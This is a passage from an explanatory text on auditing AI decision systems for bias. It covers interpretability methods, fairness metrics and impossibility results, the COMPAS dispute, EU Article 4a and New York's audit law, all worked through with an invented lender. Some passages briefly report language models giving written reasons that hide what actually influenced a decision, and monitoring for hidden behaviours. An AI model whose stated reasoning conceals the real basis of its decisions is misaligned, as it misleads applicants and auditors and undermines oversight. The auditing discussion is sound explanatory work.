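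The same technique could help to explain a single decision. An auditor could run the refused applicant's file through the lender's language model normally and then with the race direction neutralised. If the refusal became an approval, and repeated runs ruled out chance, the auditor would have good evidence that something along that direction had affected the decision, whatever the written reasons were. It might not be race alone, because the direction could also carry information that tends to accompany race. If the decision stayed the same, race could still have affected it, since the model could represent race in other ways. The auditor would also learn nothing about characteristics that nobody thought to test.

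### Readable neurons

A more ambitious approach is to interpret the model's internal parts. A *neuron* in a language model is a small unit that outputs one activation, and researchers long thought that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

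Work at Anthropic supports part of the argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

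Suppose the lender's model has a neuron for missed payments, and it fired strongly on the refused applicant's file. That would show that the model had detected the missed payment, but not whether the neuron pushed the decision towards refusal, how strongly, or whether other neurons cancelled its effect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

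The number of neurons to explain is also very large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep active for its predictions to stay almost as good. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. For a loan file of 1,000 tokens, the larger figure comes to 286 million activations. Even if each were correctly labeled, somebody would have to combine them into an explanation that a loan officer could understand. As with SHAP, they would also have to decide which other applicant to compare this one with.

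Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models for behaviour that their written reasoning does not reveal and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

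Those narrower goals suit an auditor fairly well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that have been trained further. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor of the lender's model could look for neurons that respond to religion, check whether they were active on an application, switch them off and run the application again. That could support a specific claim, such as "the decision changed when we removed this information", but no current method can certify that a list of reasons for a refusal is complete.

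### Checking written reasons against the file

A language model's reasons for a decision can expose mistakes even when they are incomplete, as can the reasons in an ordinary refusal letter. If a lender's model writes that an applicant has missed two payments, the applicant can produce records showing only one. The model's statement may not faithfully describe its computation, but the discrepancy shows that the model misread the file or that the file is wrong. The lender should then correct the error and run the application again to check whether it caused the refusal, which the false statement alone does not prove.

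Models' explanations also reveal a good deal. When Arcuschin and colleagues did not flag a combination of model and attribute as a hidden bias, 83% of the time it was because the reasoning cited the attribute too often. An auditor who finds "the applicant's religion" among the reasons for a loan decision can start asking questions without further tests.

Even explanations that omit the real influence on a decision can help an auditor who has enough of them to compare. In the pair of loan applications that differed only in religion, neither response cited religion, but the two judged the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways. Each response would have looked sensible to the applicant who received it. An auditor who sorted the lender's letters by that ratio could spot the contradiction and ask what else differed between the files.

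The lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to read the documents and fill in income, years at address and missed payments. The formula could then produce the score, and the applicant could check the three entries against their own records.

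## Measuring bias in predictions

The lender's statement that it approves applicants born abroad two-thirds as often as others summarises 1,000 applications. The lender approved 360 of the 600 applicants born in the country and 160 of the 400 born abroad. The division takes a minute, but it is only one step in a bias test:

1. Choose the decision to test.
2. Choose the groups to compare.
3. Choose the outcome that matters.
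4. Choose a measure and compute it for each group.
5. Work out how far chance could have moved the result.
6. Look for the cause of any gap.

The lender could test the scores, the model's approvals, or the final decisions after loan officers have overruled some refusals. These may give different results. For example, if officers mostly overrule refusals of local applicants, the final decisions would have a gap that the model's approvals did not.

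The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. "Born abroad" covers people who arrived last year and people who arrived 30 years ago, and the lender's model probably treats them very differently. Splitting the group would show this, but it leaves fewer people in each part. A tester who tries enough splits will find a gap by luck, since about one in 20 comparisons between groups with identical chances passes the usual test of statistical significance. Choosing the groups before looking at the results reduces this risk.

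### Selection rates

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. The lender's rate is 160 ÷ 400 = 40% for applicants born abroad and 360 ÷ 600 = 60% for the other applicants. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group, so for applicants born abroad it is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67.

The best-known benchmark for this ratio comes from American employment law. Under guidelines from 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally regards a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of *adverse impact*. The lender's ratio is well below that. But the guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions, not loans, so the lender can use the threshold only as an informal benchmark.

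Even for employers, 0.8 is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting programme has brought in unusual applicants.

*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The ratio can also be misleading when approval rates are very high or very low. A lender that approves 98% of men and 92% of women passes with a ratio of 0.94, even though it refuses women four times as often. If it approved 3% of men and 2% of women, it would fail with a ratio of 0.67, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

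### Right and wrong decisions

Selection rates don't reflect which applicants would have repaid. The lender never learns this about the people it refuses, but suppose for now that we know 420 of the applicants born in the country would repay, and 240 of those born abroad.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 336 | 144 |
| Would repay, refused | 84 | 96 |
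| Would not repay, approved | 24 | 16 |
| Would not repay, refused | 156 | 144 |
| **All applicants** | **600** | **400** |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 10% |
| Precision | 93.3% | 90% |

The *true positive rate* is the share of creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay, that the lender approves. It is 336 ÷ 420 = 80% for applicants born in the country and 144 ÷ 240 = 60% for those born abroad. The lender therefore refuses 40% of creditworthy applicants born abroad, twice the rate for those born in the country.

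The *false positive rate* is the lender's approval rate among people who would not repay, which is 24 ÷ 180 = 13.3% for the first group and 16 ÷ 160 = 10% for the second. *Precision* is the share of approved applicants who repay, 336 ÷ 360 = 93.3% and 144 ÷ 160 = 90%. A lender watches its precision because that determines its losses, but a refused applicant has more reason to care about the true positive rate.

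These three measures all depend on the threshold, whereas *calibration* concerns the score itself. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. If 75% of local applicants with 60 points would repay, so should 75% of immigrants with 60 points. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still produce unequal precision. This could happen at the lender if approved immigrants were more often just over the threshold and approved locals more often far above it.

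### Allowing for chance

Another 1,000 applicants would give slightly different figures, even if the lender changed nothing. For selection rates r₁ and r₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ]

With the lender's figures, the square root is √(0.24/600 + 0.24/400) = 0.032. The interval is therefore 20 ± 6 points, or about 14 to 26. Intervals computed this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples.

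With a tenth of the applicants, the lender would have approved 16 of 40 immigrants and 36 of 60 other applicants. The impact ratio would still be 0.67, but the interval for the difference in approval rates would run from about 0 to 40 points, and approving four more immigrants would have raised the ratio to 0.83. When numbers are this small, the EEOC's guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

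The same formula works for the other measures. The gap in true positive rates is 20 points, with an interval from about 13 to 27. The gaps in false positive rates and precision are each about three points, and both intervals include zero. So the lender has good evidence that it refuses creditworthy immigrants more often than creditworthy locals. But the immigrants it approves may well repay as reliably as the locals it approves, so a lender that reported only precision could describe the same model as even-handed.

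### Looking for the cause

Part of the lender's gap would remain even if the lender made no mistakes. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 70% of locals and 60% of immigrants, for an impact ratio of 0.86. That 10-point difference is half of the lender's 20-point gap. The other half arises because the lender's mistakes reduce approvals of immigrants more than approvals of locals.

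The lender can use the formula to help locate these mistakes. Suppose locals average 6.2 years at their address and immigrants 3.2, which fits the overall average of five. At four points a year, immigrants get 12 fewer points on average than locals for time at their address. To test whether that penalty is useful, the lender could rescore all 1,000 applications without counting any years beyond the second, reset the threshold to still approve 520 people, and compare the gaps and the losses. If the losses barely changed, much of the penalty would have been unnecessary.

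A common alternative is to compare people who are alike in other respects, as the New York regulator did with Apple Card. The choice of what to hold equal can determine the result. If the lender compared only people with the same income, time at address and missed payments, it would find no gap, because its formula gives the same score to everyone with the same three inputs. This would show that the formula doesn't use birthplace directly, but it would also hide the effect of time at address, which is the most likely cause of the overall gap.

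### Rates that cannot all be equal

It would be natural to ask the lender to equalise everything: precision, true positive rates and false positive rates. Chouldechova showed why this is usually impossible. Take a group in which a share p of the applicants would repay, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for precision. The group's good loans are then a share p × TPR of all its applicants, and its bad loans are a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision also fixes the ratio of bad loans to good ones, so

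(1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender's figures fit:

- *Born in the country:* 0.7/0.3 × 24/336 × 0.8 = 13.3%
- *Born abroad:* 0.6/0.4 × 16/144 × 0.6 = 10%

The term p/(1 − p) depends on the applicants, not the model. If the lender achieved 90% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups, its false positive rates would have to be 20.7% for locals and 13.3% for immigrants. That difference would disappear only if both groups repaid at the same rate or the model never approved a bad loan (apart from the useless case of a model that approves no good loans).

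This does not excuse the lender for refusing so many creditworthy immigrants. If it raised the rates for immigrants to match those for locals, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 13.3%, the identity shows that precision for immigrants would stay at 90%. The lender might still lack the information to do better, since time at an address may be a poor guide to the creditworthiness of people who have just arrived.

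Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups.* Among the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have the outcome.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
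- *Balance for the negative class.* People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a set of scores can satisfy all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal *base rates*, meaning that the same share of each group has the outcome. When base rates are equal, scores can satisfy all three conditions but don't necessarily do so. For instance, giving everyone the same score would satisfy them, though it would be useless to a lender.

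The lender's numbers are enough to show how the proof works. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's scores add up to the number of people in it who would repay, which gives one equation for locals and one for immigrants:

180x + 420y = 420

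160x + 240y = 240

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would repay must score 1 and everyone else must score 0. If the immigrants' repayment rate were also 70%, the two equations would be multiples of each other and have many solutions.

This argument applies however the scores are produced, even if they come from a panel of experienced loan officers. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

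### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, the risk assessment tool in the Loomis case. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, published a critique of the report.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of five or more out of ten as "higher risk". Unlike in the lender example, a positive prediction here counts against the person, so a false positive is someone the tool labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

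| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on the errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe looked at precision, the share of defendants labelled higher risk who went on to reoffend, which was similar for both groups. Other researchers confirmed that the scores were well calibrated.

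All of these percentages come from the same counts. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova concluded that a tool with equal precision must then have unequal error rates. If precision and the share of reoffenders caught had been the same for both races, the false positive rate calculated from the identity would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

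Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had lumped medium scores together with high ones. ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk. Northpointe also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. The reporters pointed to a regression that adjusted for criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending, in which Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. In Chouldechova's regression, on people who did not reoffend, such adjustments shrank the racial gap but left it large.

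Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important problem in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. The mathematical conflict does not depend on those percentages, because any difference in base rates produces it.

A more basic difficulty is that the records show arrests rather than crimes. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people in the "did not reoffend" row may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates, error rates and precision could all be misleading.

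Which measure of bias should count depends largely on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose judges added 12 months to the sentence of everyone labelled higher risk. Chouldechova's formula multiplies this extra penalty by the difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would therefore get sentences that were longer on average by 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or more than two and a half months. This is a strong reason to care about false positives when a score can lengthen a sentence, whatever the score's precision. If a high score instead brought someone extra help, the same difference could favour Black defendants.

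Chouldechova calculated that, with precision held at the white defendants' level, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, rather than the 28% it did miss, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to that for white defendants. She thought it might sometimes be better to let precision differ, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. Different thresholds would require a court or a lender to treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which raises legal problems.

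### Changing only the name

Group comparisons use real applicants, who differ in many ways. A *paired test* compares decisions on two applications that are identical except for one group marker, such as a name. The résumé experiments on language models used this design.

Suppose a consumer organisation sends the lender 200 pairs of invented applications, each with one local-sounding name and one foreign-sounding name:

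| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Lender approves both | 110 |
| Lender refuses both | 60 |
| Lender approves only the local-sounding name | 22 |
| Lender approves only the foreign-sounding name | 8 |

The net effect of the name is (22 − 8) ÷ 200, or 7 points. For n pairs, of which b split one way and c the other, the 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

which runs from about 2 to 12 points here. With the same approval rates among 400 unrelated applications, the interval would have included zero. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences in income or missed payments cannot blur the comparison.

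The lender's formula never receives a name, so it could not have caused this result. The loan officers would be the most likely cause, because they see the whole file and can overrule a refusal. If the testers ran the same pairs through the formula alone, both files in each pair would get the same score. A paired test on names would therefore show no bias in the model that approves 60% of locals and 40% of immigrants. The test detects reactions to the name itself, but not the effect of a proxy such as time at the address, which is the same in both files.

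Paired tests can also find discrimination that group comparisons miss. Suppose immigrants applied with stronger finances than locals, but loan officers approved just enough locals who would otherwise have been refused to make the two groups' approval rates equal. When both applications in a pair would otherwise have been refused, officers would still sometimes approve only the one with the local-sounding name.

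A name used as a marker of origin can also suggest social class or age, so testers should use many different names. They also have to keep the files believable. An application that changes the birthplace but keeps 20 years at the same address describes a long-settled immigrant, and testers may learn little from the result about somebody who arrived last year. Because the files are invented, the 7 points measure how the lender reacts to a name, not how many real applicants lost a loan because of one.

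### From a gap to discrimination

A gap may be legally justified. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a hiring procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer justifies it, usually by showing that the procedure is valid. Evidence of validity can include a correlation between the procedure's results and important elements of job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

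If a regulator applied the same reasoning to the lender, the lender would have to show that time at an address helps predict repayment. It would also have to consider whether another rule, such as ignoring years beyond the second, predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap. The 20-point gap would be a reason to start that inquiry, but would not be enough to settle it.

It is now doubtful that American federal agencies will start such inquiries. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing rules on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. That opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance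 Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A federal agenda described by the National Law Review scheduled the withdrawal of the EEOC's interpretive parts of the guidelines for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's credit rules changed on 21 July 2026 to reflect its view that the federal credit discrimination law does not authorise claims of disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). National origin remains a protected characteristic under that law, and states such as California and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The same 20-point gap can therefore have different legal consequences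 in different places.

A gap in approval rates can have an innocent cause, and equal rates can conceal unfair treatment. Suppose the lender kept its formula for locals but approved 60% of immigrants at random. The impact ratio would be 1.0. On average, the lender would approve 144 of the 240 immigrants who would repay, the same number as now, so creditworthy immigrants would be no better off. It would also lend to 96 immigrants who would not repay, up from 16, and many of them would end up in debt they could not manage.

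Equal rates also cover only the people who applied. If the lender's branches discouraged most immigrants from applying, those who applied anyway might be unusually well off and do as well as locals.

A test for equal error rates is only as reliable as the records of who succeeded and who failed. The lender's records count a seasonal worker who misses one winter payment as a failure. If immigrants do seasonal work more often, the lender could equalise every error rate in its records and still turn away immigrants who would have repaid the whole loan.

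## What bias reports need and what they miss

The lender could calculate its impact ratio of 0.67 only because it knew where 1,000 applicants were born. An organisation that never asks about origin, religion or disability cannot compare those groups. Even when an organisation asks, some people will leave the question blank, perhaps because they fear how it will use the answer.

Suppose another 100 applicants had left the birthplace question blank. The true ratio then depends on who they were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, set limits on such a result by supposing that everyone unknown belongs to one group. If that group has n known members, of whom the organisation selected s, and x people are unknown, then

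s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

For the lender's immigrants, the limits are 160 ÷ 500 = 32% and 260 ÷ 500 = 52%. Compared with 60% for locals, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87, so it could fall on either side of four-fifths even though only one applicant in 11 left the question blank. The lender knows how it treated these 100 people, but this narrows the range only slightly. If it approved 50 of them, the ratio must lie between 0.56 and 0.84. A larger sample would reduce the margin for chance, but it would not narrow these limits if the same share of applicants left the question blank.

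### Estimating groups from names and places

A tester without answers can estimate them. A common method starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and then adjusts for the neighbourhood. It is easiest to write in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds given name and place = odds given name × (share of the group living there ÷ share of everyone else living there)

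If 60% of people with a certain surname were born abroad, the odds that an applicant with that surname was born abroad are 1.5 to 1. If immigrants are twice as likely as locally born people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The formula assumes that, within each group, people with this surname live in the same places as everybody else. It works poorly for birthplace because immigrants' locally born children often share their surname and address.

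Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the method correctly labels 80% of the lender's immigrants and 90% of its locals, and that its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. It would label 320 immigrants and 60 locals as born abroad, and the lender approved about 43% of them. The approval rate for everyone else would be 57%, so the measured ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.67.

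These errors can also exaggerate the gap in approval rates. The method will tend to miss immigrants who arrived decades ago, took a local surname on marriage and moved to a neighbourhood with few other immigrants. These people also have long address histories, so the lender approves more of them. If it had approved 56 of the 80 immigrants whom the method missed, the measured ratio would be 0.60. A tester can measure such errors by trying the method on people whose birthplace is known, but that again requires real answers from some people.

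### What Article 4a allows

Under EU data protection law, organisations need a specific legal ground to process *special categories of personal data*, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and country of birth are not on the list, although country of birth can reveal ethnic origin. A lender that wants to test its approvals for ethnic bias therefore needs a specific legal ground for holding data on applicants' ethnic origin.

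The AI Act at first gave such a ground only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, added Article 4a, which extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU extended the ground because bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and because a tool outside the high-risk category, such as one that scores permit applications, can keep some groups from using public services.

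The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may look only for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
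- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people, bound to confidentiality, can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
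- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The lender could probably meet the first condition. The invented applications in a paired test are a kind of synthetic data, but they would not show how many points real applicants of each ethnic origin lose for having lived only a short time at their address.

Two other conditions make outside checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops the lender from giving applicants' ethnic data to an independent auditor. The auditor would have to design the tests, let the lender run them and trust the totals the lender sent back. Once the lender has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the calculation, so the report has to include anything a later reader will need.

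Article 4a is a permission that a lender can decline to use. Its second paragraph, which covers deployers, states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a lender that bought its model can choose whether to test for ethnic bias. Providers of high-risk systems have less choice, because the Act separately requires them to examine their data for bias once its high-risk duties apply.

### Loans that nobody made

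Even complete data on birthplace would leave the lender ignorant of its most serious mistakes. The true positive rates of 80% for locals and 60% for immigrants assumed that somebody knew which refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 336 | 144 |
| Approved and did not repay | 24 | 16 |
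| Refused, outcome unknown | 240 | 240 |

The lender can still calculate precision, the measure on which it looks even-handed. But the true positive rate for locals is 336 ÷ (336 + u), where u is the number of refused locals who would have repaid. Since u could be anything from 0 to 240, the rate could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. For immigrants, the same calculation gives 37.5% to 100%. The lender therefore cannot rule out from its own records that it treats creditworthy immigrants better than creditworthy locals, or much worse.

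The lender could find out by lending to a random tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse, 24 from each group. On the earlier figures, about eight of the locals and ten of the immigrants would repay. Those numbers are too small for a reliable comparison, and the other 30 borrowers would default, harming both themselves and the lender. A cheaper approach is to check whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But people another lender accepted were probably better risks than people every lender turned down.

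### Choices that hide a gap

A tester with good data still has to decide whom to count and how. Suppose 200 of the lender's 400 immigrant applicants arrived recently, and the lender approved 40 of these newcomers and 120 of the 200 longer-settled immigrants. The settled immigrants then have the same 60% approval rate as locals, while the newcomers have a 20% approval rate and an impact ratio of 0.33. The combined impact ratio of 0.67 for everyone born abroad doesn't show this difference.

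Pooling applications from several lenders can almost remove the gap. If the lender bought its model, the provider might test the model on applications from all its customers. Suppose the other lenders had 9,000 applicants, with the same proportions of locals and immigrants as this lender, and approved 60% of each group. Adding this lender's 1,000 applicants gives approval rates of 60% for locals and 58% for immigrants, a ratio of 0.97. The lender could post the provider's report on its website, and every number would be correct, but the report wouldn't show the gap among the lender's own applicants.

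A bias test can also miss a gap if its threshold differs from the one used in practice. Suppose an employer's tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. A test at the median shows no gap. But if the employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.43. The lender approves 52% of applicants, so a test at the median would come close to its real practice, but few employers interview half of their applicants.

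Bias test results also go out of date. A lender that retrains its model, changes its approval threshold or starts to attract different applicants can have a new gap between groups within weeks, while last year's report remains on its website.

Finding the cause of a gap requires more access than finding the gap. A lender with its own formula can change it and rescore everyone, but a lender that rents a model and receives only scores needs the provider's help to do this. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, simulated this lack of access with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The model predicted which students would finish their courses, so that advisers could contact those at risk. The researchers tried six ways of correcting its scores without changing the model.

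The six corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions of these methods used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases in which the measures on a dashboard converge while students face the same errors or worse ones. They studied one college under simulated constraints and treat the findings as indicative. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting outside testers run any test they like through an interface that doesn't reveal the vendor's proprietary parameters.

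### New York's published audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory public bias audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and the characteristics it will assess.

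The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median. The posted summary has to include:

- the date of the audit, and the source of its data
- the number of applicants in each category, with the rates and ratios
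- the number of people whose category is unknown
- the date on which the employer began using the tool

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify the omission and still report the category's numbers. They must not fill gaps in the data by inferring people's race or sex. When an employer has too few records of its own, auditors may use other employers' records or invented *test data*.

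The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rules illustrate the calculation with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. This law would let an employer post that result and keep using the tool. General discrimination law still applies, but a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it. Some posted figures can also mean little because the groups are small. The example has only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women.

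Many tools fall outside the law because its rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight needs no audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, notes that the rules also do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. At the invented lender, an audit of the tool alone would not test the loan officers' power to overrule refusals.

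*Null Compliance* (2024), an early study by Wright and colleagues, found only 13 different audit reports. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting that number. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that anyone broke the law. Gerchick and colleagues recount that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were above 0.8. But employers with worse results may have had good reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, so the percentage is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

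Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports that 31 organisations had posted. They could find audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since each audit contains many ratios. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

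Missing data made most of the results hard to interpret. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their limits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns all the unknown applicants to one group at a time. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would fall to 28%.

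Some reports had little connection with the employers that posted them. Several companies' audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, appeared to contain results from the same underlying analysis. The rules on pooled data may well permit this, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer. Of the reports, 16% used test data, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

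Eticas, a company that sells these audits, also found problems with the framework while building software for them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) write that other cities and states should reconsider several matters, including the data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself.

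### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies that had posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

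Few people complained, and those who tried may not have got through. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A rejected candidate would also have struggled to know what to complain about, because an employer that ignores the law doesn't tell candidates it used a tool.

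The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to find unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the recommendations it accepted, because the department will seldom discover an employer that posts nothing if it waits for complaints.

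The department's approach may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation and tested it much more than New York requires. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of how the city did this. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests and their results.

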